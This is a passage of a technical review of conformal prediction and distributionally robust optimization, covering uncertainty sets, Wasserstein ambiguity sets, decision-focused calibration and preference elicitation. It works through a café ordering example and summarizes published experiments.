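Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, cite a 2021 result by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showing that no method can produce useful sets with guaranteed coverage for each context $z$ if the distribution can be anything. If the distribution of errors changes smoothly with the context, a method can give more weight to held-out cases similar to the new one. Zhao and colleagues show that the error in coverage at a given context then shrinks at the rate $(\log n/n)^{s/(2s+d)}$,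 where $s$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of context variables. If $s = 1$ and we ignore the logarithm, a thousandfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of ten with one context variable, but by less than half with ten.

### The first conformal sets in robust optimization

Johnstone and Cox built an ellipsoid in two phases, much as Hong and colleagues do. They chose the split version because the full version can produce sets that are not convex. Their final formula takes the covariance from the held-out part of the data, which would break the guarantee, but their description of the method correctly takes it from the other part. On simulated problems with two or ten uncertain costs, coverage was much closer to the target than with ellipsoids that assume normal data, but the decisions were no better. In two of the three scenarios, ignoring uncertainty gave a lower cost at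 the chosen quantile than either kind of set. The sets did not depend on a context, which Johnstone and Cox left as an extension.

Using context helped in a shortest-path problem that Sun and colleagues simulated, with 40 road segments whose costs depend on observed features. At a 90% target, the 90th-percentile cost of the chosen route averaged 1,769 with their box and 1,843 with their ellipsoid, compared with 2,598 for an ellipsoid that ignored the features. A method based on the most similar past cases averaged 2,059, but its sets covered 65% of outcomes whatever the target. The box covered less than its target at all six levels they tried, by up to six percentage points. Their theorem rules out such a shortfall on average, so either chance or the implementation must have caused it.

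Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023), in *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, allow sets in several pieces. A generative model draws $K$ possible outcomes for the given context, and the score of $u$ is its distance to the nearest one. The set is therefore a union of $K$ balls with the same radius. If a street festival may or may not go ahead, the set might run from 45 to 55 litres and from 85 to 95, with a gap in between. The gap makes no difference for a linear cost, since the worst case is at one end of the set, but it can matter when the cost is highest for intermediate values.

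Patel and colleagues also bound the extra cost of planning for the worst case. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of $u$, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ the robust worst-case cost exceeds the best cost achievable in hindsight by no more than $L$ times the width of the set. For example, if $L$ is €2 per litre and the set is 14 litres wide, the difference is at most €28. A smaller set therefore gives a tighter bound, but it does not always lower the cost.

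### Learning the shape from the decision

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, choose the shape by its effect on the decision. Their set is a polytope around the forecast, with the score

$$s(z,u) = \max_k \big\{ w_k \cdot (u - \hat f(z)) + b_k \big\}.$$

An algorithm adjusts the directions $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ of the flat sides to minimize the average worst-case cost on a learning sample, recomputing the threshold for each shape it tries. It then replaces the final threshold with one computed on fresh data, because a set chosen for its low cost tends to be too small.

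The test on real data uses 768 building designs. A model predicts each building's heating and cooling loads from eight features, such as wall area and orientation, and the decision divides one unit of budget between controlling the two loads. Each of 80 random partitions used 320 buildings for fitting the forecast model, 160 for learning the set's shape, 144 for setting the final threshold and 144 for testing. The target coverage was 90%. Regret in the table is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight.

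| Set | Coverage | Worst-case cost | Regret | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned polygon | 90.0% | 0.236 | 0.056 | 1.15 |
| Learned polygon, no fresh data | 89.4% | 0.231 | 0.056 | 1.09 |
| Best of 20 random polygons | 90.7% | 0.266 | 0.064 | 2.93 |
| Rectangle | 91.0% | 0.279 | 0.047 | 0.81 |
| Union of balls | 90.6% | 0.302 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| Disc | 90.5% | 0.339 | 0.076 | 0.88 |
| Set trained by a neural network | 90.6% | 0.360 | 0.044 | 0.74 |
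| Square | 90.7% | 0.386 | 0.038 | 0.87 |
| Polygon with minimal area | 90.6% | 0.409 | 0.071 | 0.77 |

The learned polygon had the lowest worst-case cost of all the sets with a guarantee, although it was larger than most of them. The plain square led to the cheapest decisions, as measured by regret, even though its worst-case cost was among the highest. The algorithm that learned the polygon was trained to lower the worst-case cost, which is the figure the decision maker can promise, rather than the cost that actually follows.

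Results on simulated data were similar. With a linear cost, the learned polygon's worst case was 0.054, compared with 0.074 for the union of balls and 0.100 for the rectangle. In a stocking problem with different penalties for surplus and shortage, the polygon and the union of balls tied at 0.783.

The experiments give only weak evidence that fresh data are needed. Without fresh data, coverage fell by 0.6 percentage points on the buildings and did not fall on the main simulated problems. But these polygons had four sides and only two free parameters for their shape, which limits overfitting. With four uncertain quantities, coverage without fresh data did fall below the target.

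Learning is also slow. A run on the buildings took 860 seconds on average, including attempts to find the exact optimum, while most of the other sets took less than two seconds. The time for an exact solution rose from 0.1 seconds with 20 learning points to 326 seconds with 600. An approximate method took about two seconds at every size, and its worst-case costs were 1–9% higher.

### Choosing among forecast models

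A hospital may have several diagnostic models, each trained on different patients, and want to use the one that leads to the best treatment decisions. If it picks the model that looks best on the data used to calibrate them all, it runs the same risk as an analyst who chooses among several uncertainty sets after seeing the data.

Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, study how much this matters and how to avoid it. Their faster algorithm, E-CROMS, selects a model as the hospital might, by computing the robust decision for every past case under each model and picking the model with the lowest average loss. The loss of coverage disappears as data accumulate but can be substantial before then. For ten models and 200 cases, a standard bound on the errors of ten empirical distributions allows a shortfall of about 10 percentage points.

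A second algorithm, F-CROMS, has a finite-sample guarantee and does not split the data. It includes model selection in the test by repeating the selection for each candidate outcome of the new case, as though that outcome had been observed. This treats old and new cases the same way but takes much more computation. A third, CROiMS, picks a model for each patient, and its coverage for a given patient is correct only in the limit of large samples.

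Splitting the data is simpler. Zhao and colleagues use one part to set provisional thresholds, a second to compare the candidate scores' worst-case costs, and a third to recalculate the chosen score's threshold. The average guarantee is then exact, however many candidates there were. The "best of 20 random polygons" in the building experiment also worked this way. Chen and colleagues label it F-CROMS, but it chose among random shapes instead of forecast models and gave up part of the data, so its result is weak evidence about the original algorithm.

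The exact guarantee requires choosing the number of balls $K$ independently of the points that determine the final radius. Patel and colleagues choose $K$ by comparing the sizes of the resulting sets on separate data, but they calculate the trial radii from those same points. Their choice of $K$ therefore still depends on the points, and the guarantee does not strictly apply. Recomputing the radius on unused data would fix this.

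### Naming a target instead of a coverage level

Some decision makers find it easier to name an acceptable result than a coverage level. Zhao and colleagues show that the same conformal score can be used with either. Suppose the café bakes cakes for a market where the forecast price is €10, and baking $x$ cakes costs $0.05x^2$ euros. If the conformal set allows the price to be off by €2, the robust decision is to plan for €8 and bake 80 cakes, which earns at least €320 at any price in the set.

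Alternatively, the café asks for a profit of €480 if the forecast is right, and wants that profit to be as insensitive as possible to forecast errors. Let $\tau$ be the target and $k$ the largest shortfall per unit of score, so that

$$\tau - \text{profit}(x,u) \le k\, s(z,u) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The café chooses $x$ to make $k$ as small as possible. Each cake brings in one euro less when the price drops by a euro, so $k$ equals the number of cakes, and the smallest number that earns €480 at the forecast price is again 80. A target of €495 would require 90 cakes, which is the robust decision for a price error of up to €1. A higher target corresponds to a smaller set.

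The number $k$ is also the rate at which guaranteed profit falls as the set widens, about €80 for each extra euro. If about 5% of price errors fall between €2 and €3, covering one more percentage point of errors means widening the set by 20 cents, which costs about €16. With 200 independent held-out errors, the café can estimate the coverage for every target at once to within 8.7 percentage points at 90% confidence. The correspondence requires a convex problem in which the uncertainty affects only one objective, and it can fail with several uncertain constraints.

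Zhao and colleagues tested the robust version on data from a Chinese online grocer, covering 97 days and 50,000 store-product pairs. A neural network forecast seven days of demand, and the decision was a delivery schedule for those days. They kept about 7,000 fairly stable pairs, used 500 for testing and calibrated on the rest. At 90% coverage, the cheapest conformal set reduced costs by 7.7% compared with the forecast alone, 20.4% compared with sets built from similar past cases, and 27.0% compared with an ellipsoid that ignored the forecast. Sets that limited the total deviation worked best at every coverage level. Using a second model to predict the error size and adjust the set, as Sun and colleagues do, did not consistently help, perhaps because the second model added its own errors.

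Two features of the design make these results look better than they should. Before computing costs, the researchers multiplied demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which raises it by 10% on average and penalizes anyone who orders exactly the forecast. They also calibrated on other stores and products from the same week as the test, but a grocer placing orders on Monday does not yet have that week's sales from any store. In a simulated problem of choosing items within a budget, which did not use such random factors, the best conformal set gave an average value of 1,311 at the 90% level, the same as the forecast alone. The method based on similar cases gave 1,051.

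### When the data drift

If the café opens a terrace in June, its forecast errors in spring may be a poor guide to those in summer. The forecast model can be out of date without affecting the guarantee because, as Sun and colleagues point out, only the held-out cases have to match the new ones. Recalibrating on recent days therefore restores the average guarantee, provided that those days and the next one are exchangeable. Nineteen recent days are enough at $\epsilon = 5\%$, but one such sample in twenty gives a set with coverage below about 85%.

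Sometimes only the mix of contexts changes. If hot days become twice as common relative to other days, and errors on each kind of day stay the same, the café can give hot days twice the weight in the ranking. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this keeps the average guarantee exact when the ratio is known, but coverage is only approximate when the ratio is estimated.

Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that, when the data drift in an unknown way, the loss of coverage is at most an average distance between the data as they arrived and the data with the new case swapped with an old one. Slight drift therefore reduces coverage only slightly, but nobody can calculate this distance from the data, so the café cannot calculate its own limit on the loss. Chen and colleagues adapt the bound to show how much coverage can be lost by reusing the learning data.

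Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a repair in 2021 that needs no assumption about the drift. After each day $t$, the café updates the miss rate it uses for the next set:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma(\epsilon - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next set larger. Since $\epsilon_t$ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the total of all the updates is limited, and the long-run share of misses must approach $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting value of 5%, the share over a year is within 5.5 percentage points of the target. This is a guarantee about the whole year, and the misses may still cluster on hot days.

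### When the decision changes the data

When a café runs out of milk, its sales records omit the demand it couldn't meet. Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to estimate this missing demand. If the held-out cases include these estimates, the guarantee applies to estimated demand, which may be lower than true demand.

The problem is worse if the decision is an input to the forecast. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) consider decisions such as the settings of a chemical process, where a model predicts the outcome of each setting. They accept a setting only if its whole conformal set lies within the required limits. But an optimizer searches for settings with good predicted outcomes, and the model is disproportionately likely to be too optimistic about those settings.

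Ovalle and colleagues claim that an accepted setting is truly acceptable with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, assuming that acceptance and coverage are independent given whether the setting is truly acceptable. This assumption does not justify the claim. Suppose that 10 settings are good and 1,000 are bad, that the outcomes have no noise, and that the conformal sets miss the true outcome for 5% of each kind. As many as 50 bad settings may then be accepted, along with at most 10 good ones. Independence among the good settings does not prevent this. A bad setting can be accepted only if its set misses the true outcome, so assuming independence among the bad settings amounts to assuming that none is ever accepted. The method did reach its target rates in their experiments, so the failure need not be common.

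Testing the finished decision on fresh data, as ROBIST does, provides a guarantee regardless of how the optimizer found the decision. If 59 independent trials produce no failures, the test shows at significance level $\alpha = 5\%$ that the probability of failure is at most $\epsilon = 5\%$. If a café's larger displays attract more customers, it has to collect its held-out data under the new display policy, because demand under the old one no longer matches.

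## Sizing sets by the cost of the decision

A set that contains the true distribution guarantees more than most decision makers use. For example, a café that wants to know the average cost of its milk order only needs a bound on that cost. A set of distributions can provide this bound even when the set doesn't contain the true distribution.

### Bounding an average cost with a test

Suppose each spoiled litre costs the café €1 and each litre of unmet demand €3. On the ten recorded days, with sales from 40 to 62 litres, an order of 54 litres has the lowest average cost, €8 a day. Choosing the decision with the lowest average cost on past data is called sample average approximation. The €8 is probably too low an estimate of the average cost on future days, because the café picked the order to suit those ten days.

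A year after their work on uncertainty sets, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, proposed replacing the sample with the confidence region $\mathcal{P}$ of a goodness-of-fit test. The café then solves

$$\bar z = \min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[c(x,u)],$$

where $c(x,u)$ is the cost of order $x$ when demand is $u$. With confidence at least $1-\alpha$, the true average cost of the chosen order is at most $\bar z$. As with the uncertainty sets, the guarantee holds whenever $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true distribution, so it is valid for finite samples if the test is.

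The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is valid for finite samples, but its bound can be very loose. If demand can be anything from 0 to 120 litres and $\alpha$ is 10%, the test with ten observations allows 37% of days to have demand of 120. The robust order is then 102 litres, with a worst-case average cost of €73. With 100 days in the same proportions, the order falls to a sensible 55 litres, but the worst-case average is still €38, mostly because the test still allows some days at the far end of the range. Without a known upper limit on demand, the worst-case cost is infinite. Bertsimas and colleagues solve this by adding a second test, which limits the average of a function that grows at least as fast as the cost.

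They also show why the choice of test matters in large samples. If a test eventually rejects every wrong distribution, the robust decision converges to the best one. A test of means and covariances never rejects a wrong distribution that has the correct mean and covariance, so its decisions need not converge. In their inventory and portfolio experiments, the method gave better guarantees than existing approaches based on ambiguity sets. With small and moderate samples, its decisions were much more stable than those of sample average approximation and performed as well or better, while with large samples the two methods performed similarly.

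### Wasserstein balls

A popular alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share $p$ of the probability over a distance $d$ counts as $p \times d$, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Raising demand by 2 litres every day gives a distance of 2, as does raising it by 20 litres on one day in ten. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a given radius of its centre, which is usually the sample.

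The ball includes distributions with unobserved values, unlike the divergence sets that exclude them. Its worst case is also easy to compute. If the cost is the largest of several linear functions of $u$ and $u$ is unrestricted, the worst average cost is the sample average cost plus the radius times the steepest slope, as Guo (2026) shows in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*.

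For the café, the steepest slope is €3 per litre, so a radius of 2 litres adds €6 to the average cost of every order. The promise rises from €8 to €14, but the best order is still 54 litres. The radius changes the decision only if the slope depends on the decision, as it does in a portfolio. If distance is Euclidean, the slope there is the length of the vector of weights, so a larger radius favours spreading the money more evenly.

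A radius large enough to cover the true distribution shrinks slowly as the sample size $N$ grows. For $m$ uncertain quantities, the standard radius is proportional to $N^{-1/\max(m,2)}$. Halving it takes four times the data with one or two quantities and about 1,000 times the data with ten.

A better proof would not fix this. Suppose ten quantities are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Balls of radius 0.42 around 1,000 sample points cover less than half of the cube, even if none of them overlap. At least half of the true probability is therefore more than 0.42 away from every sample point, so the distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least 0.21. With a million points, the same argument gives a distance of at least 0.10.

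The average of the ten quantities is much easier to estimate. With 1,000 observations, a one-sided margin of 0.0037 is enough for 90% confidence, while a Wasserstein radius of 0.21 gives a margin of 0.066. Most of the radius protects against changes that barely affect this average.

The radius also depends on how heavy the distribution's tails are, which the sample does not determine. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contrast this with conformal prediction, whose correction does not require knowing how heavy the tails are.

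If groups of quantities are independent, a set that uses this fact shrinks faster, as Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) show in *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define a set by the cost of decisions rather than by distance between distributions. Subject to a limit on spread, it contains every distribution whose average cost exceeds the sample average by at most a fixed margin for every available decision. The margin shrinks at roughly $N^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension, although the constants can depend on the problem. The set can still cover the true distribution with high confidence at this small margin because it leaves distributions almost unrestricted wherever the cost does not depend on them. But if the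 worst-case average cost exceeds the sample average by the full margin for every decision, the robust decision is the one with the lowest sample average.

### Missing the distribution and bounding the cost

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, went further and gave up coverage of the distribution. The set contains only reweightings $w_1, \dots, w_N$ of the observed data that satisfy

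$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log(N w_i) \le \frac{\chi^2_{1,\,1-\alpha}}{2N}.$$

For the café's ten days and $\alpha = 10\%$, the distributions in this set have average demands ranging from 47.0 to 53.4 litres. Every distribution in the set gives zero probability to sales of 51 litres, because the café never sold exactly that amount. If demand is continuous, the set therefore never contains the true distribution.

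The range still contains the true average whenever at least one reweighting in the set has that average, even if the reweighting is wrong in other respects. Art Owen's 1988 theorem on empirical likelihood implies that the probability that the range contains the true average approaches $1-\alpha$ as the sample grows. The same holds for the average cost of any order chosen in advance.

With a fixed list of outcomes, this is the G-test region with one degree of freedom instead of $n-1$. For 100 possible outcomes and $\alpha = 10\%$, the chi-squared threshold falls from 117.4 to 2.7. The larger threshold allows for errors in 99 free probabilities, but an average cost is only one weighted sum of them.

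In large samples, the worst average cost is approximately the sample average plus

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\text{threshold}}{N}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cost. If that is €8 and the café has 1,000 observations, covering the distribution adds €2.74 to the promised cost, and covering the one average adds €0.42. A café that insisted on covering the distribution would need 43 times as much data to get the same margin.

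Lam checked this in a stocking problem with 30 observations, a fixed order of 30 units and $\alpha = 5\%$. With the full threshold, the range of average costs contained the true value in 99.6% of 1,000 simulations for five possible demand levels, and in all of them for ten or more. With one degree of freedom, this share stayed between 94% and 96%. When demand was continuous, the share was 91.9% with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50.

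The shortfall in small samples is one drawback of the smaller set, because the guarantee holds only as the sample size tends to infinity. For the café's ten days, Student's t-test at the same $\alpha$ gives a wider range for average demand, from 46.3 to 53.7 litres. That range is exact if demand is normal, so the reweighted range is too narrow in that case.

The other drawback is that the threshold of 2.7 covers one decision chosen in advance, while an optimizer chooses after seeing the data. When Lam required the ranges for 20 different orders to be correct simultaneously, the one-degree threshold achieved this in only 82–87% of simulations instead of 95%. A larger threshold, based on how strongly the costs of different orders move together, raised simultaneous coverage to 93–96%. Orders of 54 and 55 litres have nearly the same cost every day, so protecting both requires only a slightly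 larger threshold than protecting one.

(In this experiment, unsold goods fetch 5 per unit but cost only 3, so the best order is always the largest possible. The results therefore test the cost bounds but show nothing about the quality of the decisions.)

### A Bayesian version for every concave constraint

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) gives smaller sets that are not tied to a single cost function. The analyst starts with a prior over the unknown probabilities and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If a decision meets a constraint for all probabilities in the set, then it meets that constraint under the true probabilities with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee covers every constraint that is concave in the probabilities, including limits on an average cost.

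This guarantee fixes the sales record and lets the true demand distribution vary, whereas the usual guarantee does the reverse. If a manager stocks many products and has an accurate prior, at most a share $\alpha$ of the products with the same sales record will break the constraint.

One of these sets has the shape of the G-test region, with a relative-entropy limit of about $\log(1/\alpha)/N$. On the chi-squared scale, that is a threshold of 4.6 at $\alpha = 10\%$, whether there are three outcomes or 100. In large samples, this set is 1.67 times as wide as the smallest convex set with the same Bayesian guarantee. With five outcomes, a set that covers the distribution is 2.4 times as wide as that smallest set, and with 20 outcomes it is 4.2 times as wide.

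Gupta tested the sets on a portfolio of 12 US industry indices. The true distribution gave equal probability to 72 months of actual returns, and the investor saw $N$ random draws from it. The investor maximized expected return while keeping conditional value at risk over the worst tenth of months at or below 3%. Over 1,000 simulations for each sample size:

- Sample average approximation broke the 3% limit about half the time, even with very large samples.
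- Sets that covered the distribution kept risk well below 3%, but earned much less. With about 250 observations, the only portfolio they could guarantee was sometimes to invest nothing.
- The smaller sets kept within the limit at least 90% of the time, with returns fairly close to those of sample average approximation.

The set-up favoured the smaller sets because the prior was centred on equal probabilities, and the true probabilities were equal. Gupta reports similar results with unequal true probabilities, but a strong prior that was wrong made the sets unreliable in small samples.

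### Choosing the radius by its consequences

These thresholds still come from formulas, but a decision maker can also try several radii and compare the resulting costs. Suppose the café's demand is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 6.32, and its uncertainty set runs from $50 - \rho$ to $50 + \rho$ litres. The robust order is $50 + \rho/2$, which makes the cost the same at both ends of the set.

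| Radius $\rho$ | Outcomes missed | Order | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 | €10.09 |
| 4.0 | 53% | 52.0 | €8.59 |
| 8.5 | 18% | 54.3 | €8.03 |
| 12.4 | 5% | 56.2 | €8.38 |
| 16.3 | 1% | 58.1 | €9.32 |
| 20.8 | 0.1% | 60.4 | €10.92 |

The set with the lowest average cost misses 18% of outcomes. Smaller sets raise the average cost and miss more outcomes, while larger sets raise the average cost but miss fewer. At 99.9% coverage, the café's average cost is higher than if it ignored uncertainty and ordered 50 litres.

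In practice, the café has to estimate such a table from held-out data. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, do this for both columns, using regret instead of cost. Conformal risk control starts from a tolerated average loss and finds a set size. They reverse the order, taking a size as given and estimating the loss. If the loss never exceeds $B$ and averages $\bar\ell$ over $n$ held-out cases, a simple version of their estimate is

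$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell + \frac{B}{n+1}.$$

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With nine misses in 199 held-out days, the estimated miss rate is $10/200 = 5\%$.

Their main theorem is that this estimate is, on average over held-out samples, at least the true expected loss. This guarantee is weak, because the plain average $\bar\ell$ is already correct on average for a radius fixed in advance. If the true miss rate is 5%, about a third of 199-day samples give an estimate below it. Zhou and Zhu also provide a margin that makes the estimate safe with a stated confidence, but at 90% confidence it raises the 5% to about 15%. For miss rates, an exact binomial bound is much tighter and gives about 7%.

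Neither the theorem nor the margin covers a radius picked after looking at the curve. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the data, using one part to draw the curve and the other to recalculate the miss rate and regret of the chosen radius.

Guo uses one model to predict the centre of a Wasserstein ball and another to predict its radius. The usual proof still works because it requires only that the ball contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. A good forecast could therefore justify a smaller ball than the raw sample would. Guo also considers certificate coverage, the probability that the promised cost is at least the true average cost. This is a weaker target because the promised cost can be high enough even when the ball does not contain the true distribution.

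Guo calibrates the radius with split conformal prediction, treating each past problem as one held-out case. The method needs to know how far each past forecast was from the true distribution. That distance can't be measured from one day's sales, so the method requires simulated problems or plenty of later data on each one. In experiments on stocking problems and on simulated and real portfolios, calibration could make the guarantees more reliable, but it did not consistently lead to smaller radii or better decisions.

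The decision can also determine the shape of the set. Wang, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, train the size and shape together. Their algorithm solves the robust problem, calculates how the solution would change if the set changed slightly, and adjusts the set to lower the average cost. A limit on conditional value at risk keeps constraint violations rare. They report that these sets outperform standard ones in portfolio and inventory problems. Their guarantee holds on average over a family of related problems, such as a shop's possible stock levels, so violations may be more frequent at a particular level. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, similarly use the structure of the cost to design a set of distributions.

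Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that such training ties the set to one task, and instead use held-out data to correct the forecast. For example, if demand exceeds the forecast's 90% level on 20% of held-out days, their method raises that level and applies the same correction to every distribution in the set. The corrected set may need a smaller radius, and it can be used for other decisions. In simulations and a study of power outages, this correction led to lower regret than refitting the forecast model, mainly when refitting could not remove the model's errors.

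### The case for covering the distribution

The strongest argument for full coverage is that it protects every decision simultaneously, including those not yet considered. Gupta proves that a closed convex set must have full coverage to do this. If such a set doesn't contain the true probabilities, a flat boundary separates them from it. That boundary defines a linear constraint that holds for every distribution in the set but fails for the true one. So a set that protects all linear constraints at once with confidence $1-\alpha$ must contain the true probabilities with that confidence.

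Gupta's smaller sets protect each decision separately, so the guarantee can fail when new information affects which decision is chosen. Suppose several portfolios are equally good in the robust problem, and an investor uses extra data to choose among them. The choice then depends on the true distribution in a way that the original posterior did not take into account. A set that covers the distribution does not have this problem. The smaller sets also rely on concavity. Gupta gives a convex quadratic constraint for which any valid set must be about as large as a full confidence region.

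A Wasserstein ball also helps if conditions change. Its guarantee holds for every distribution inside it, as Long and colleagues stress, so a radius larger than necessary covers some drift in demand. A threshold designed for the average cost under one fixed distribution does not protect against such drift.

Tuning on realized cost can also overfit. In the café example, the set with 95% coverage costs €0.35 a day more than the best one, but it would look cheaper on 50 held-out days roughly one time in five. If ten decisions all cost €8 and their held-out averages have independent errors of about €1, the lowest average will be about €6.50. When the decisions are tested on the same days, their errors are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

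Held-out data remove the bias, but Bertsimas and colleagues object that setting aside half the sample makes an already unstable decision less stable. They add that the usual t-based bound on held-out cost can fail badly at realistic sample sizes. Like the bootstrap, this bound is unreliable when large losses are rare.

For anyone who can list the relevant decisions in advance, there is a middle course. Dividing $\alpha$ equally among them protects them all, and the threshold grows slowly with their number. For 100 possible outcomes, 1,000 observations and $\alpha = 10\%$:

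| What the set protects | Chi-squared threshold | Margin, in standard deviations of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Ten decisions | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 decisions | 15.1 | 0.12 |
| Every possible cost function | 117.4 | 0.34 |

The last row gives the ordinary threshold for covering the distribution, because Pearson's statistic equals the largest squared error, in standard units, over all possible cost functions. The row for 1,000 decisions needs the most caution in small samples, because it relies on a large-sample approximation for errors that occur 0.01% of the time.

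## Sets of utility functions built from people's answers

The methods described so far size a set from a record of past outcomes, such as daily milk sales. Preference robust optimization deals with uncertainty about a person's utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. There is no such record of a utility function, and few people could write theirs down, but most can say which of two options they prefer. Each answer rules out the functions that are inconsistent with it. The remaining functions form a value set, and the modeller picks the decision with the highest worst-case utility over that set.

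### Three answers and two suppliers

Suppose a café owner is choosing between two milk suppliers, each scored out of ten for price (higher is cheaper) and freshness. Hill Farm scores 7 and 5, and Lake Dairy scores 3 and 8. The owner's utility is a weighted sum of the two scores, with an unknown weight $u$ on price and $1-u$ on freshness. Hill Farm's utility is then $5+2u$, and Lake Dairy's is $8-5u$.

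An analyst asks the owner about imaginary suppliers. The owner prefers one that scores 2 and 8 to one that scores 8 and 2, so

$$2u + 8(1-u) \ge 8u + 2(1-u), \quad\text{or}\quad u \le 0.5.$$

The owner then prefers 9 and 4 over 2 and 7, so $u \ge 0.3$. Finally, the owner prefers 2 and 7 over 8 and 3, so $u \le 0.4$.

| Answers so far | Weights left | Hill Farm, worst case | Lake Dairy, worst case | Decision |
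|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Hill Farm |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Lake Dairy |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 | Hill Farm |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | Lake Dairy |

The suppliers tie at $u = 3/7$, or about 0.43. After the third answer, Lake Dairy is better for every remaining weight, so the analyst can stop without knowing the exact weight.

The owner could instead minimize the worst-case regret, which is the most utility the owner could lose by not picking the better supplier. After two answers, this rule picks Lake Dairy, because it could be at most 0.5 worse than Hill Farm, while Hill Farm could be 0.9 worse than Lake Dairy.

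In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015), Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage use a set of whole utility functions instead of weights. The decision maker compares lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The set contains every utility function that agrees with the answers and has a stated shape, such as concave for a person who dislikes risk.

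The assumed shape of the utility function can matter as much as the answers. Let €0 have utility 0 and €200 have utility 1. If the owner prefers a certain €80 to an even chance of €200 or nothing, €80 has a utility of at least 0.5. More money is never worse, so €140 also has a utility of at least 0.5. If the function is also concave, the bound for €140 rises to 0.75, even though no question involved that amount.

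*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) extends the approach to prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities, so their answers have to narrow down both the utility function and the function that describes the distortion.

### Choosing the next question

One strategy is to shrink the set as fast as possible. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) sets the probability in each lottery so that the answer halves the range of an unknown utility value.

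Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose questions for their effect on the decision instead. For each possible question $q$, they assume the least helpful answer $a$, and then find the best decision for the set $U(q,a)$ that would remain:

$$\max_q \min_a \max_x \min_{u \in U(q,a)} \text{utility}(x,u).$$

In the supplier example, a first question that splits the weights at 0.5 guarantees a utility of at least 5.5 whatever the owner answers. Asking "Hill Farm or Lake Dairy?" splits them at 3/7 and raises the guarantee to 5.86. The better question is obvious with two suppliers, but 25 options can be paired in 300 ways, each giving a possible question, and several questions may be necessary.

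Vayanos and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, scoring the guarantee on a scale from 0 (no questions asked) to 1 (full knowledge of the utility). After ten questions, the lowest guarantee among 50 people, which their method is designed to raise, averaged 0.91 across data sets, compared with 0.54 for random questions and 0.50 for the best of four other methods. A competing method that updates a probability distribution did slightly better on the true rank of the recommended option, averaging 4.0 compared with 4.3.

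### When answers contradict each other

Much of this work assumes people answer without error. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) assumes consistent answers to ensure that the set is not empty, but acknowledges that real answers may be inconsistent. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) still assumes a single true utility function and no errors in the answers.

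Chen and Liu (2026) cite evidence in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* that people's risky choices are only about 75–85% consistent. Suppose a person gives the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, each answer is wrong about 11% of the time. A set built by taking ten answers at face value contains the true weights only if all ten are correct, which happens just 30% of the time.

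Most of these failures would go unnoticed. If the café owner's true weight is 0.45, the third answer was a mistake. The set from 0.3 to 0.4 still looks reasonable, but it excludes 0.45 and leads to the wrong supplier.

A contradiction at least shows that something is wrong. Suppose the owner answers the first question again a week later and now prefers the cheap supplier, so $u \ge 0.5$. No weight satisfies both this and $u \le 0.4$, so the set is empty and there is no worst case to plan for.

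One fix is to assume a limit on how many answers are wrong, as Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair did in 2013. If at most one of the owner's four answers is wrong, the weight is either between 0.3 and 0.4 (if the repeated answer was the mistake) or exactly 0.5 (if the third answer was).

Vayanos and colleagues allow a margin instead. If the person prefers A to B in question $k$, they require only that

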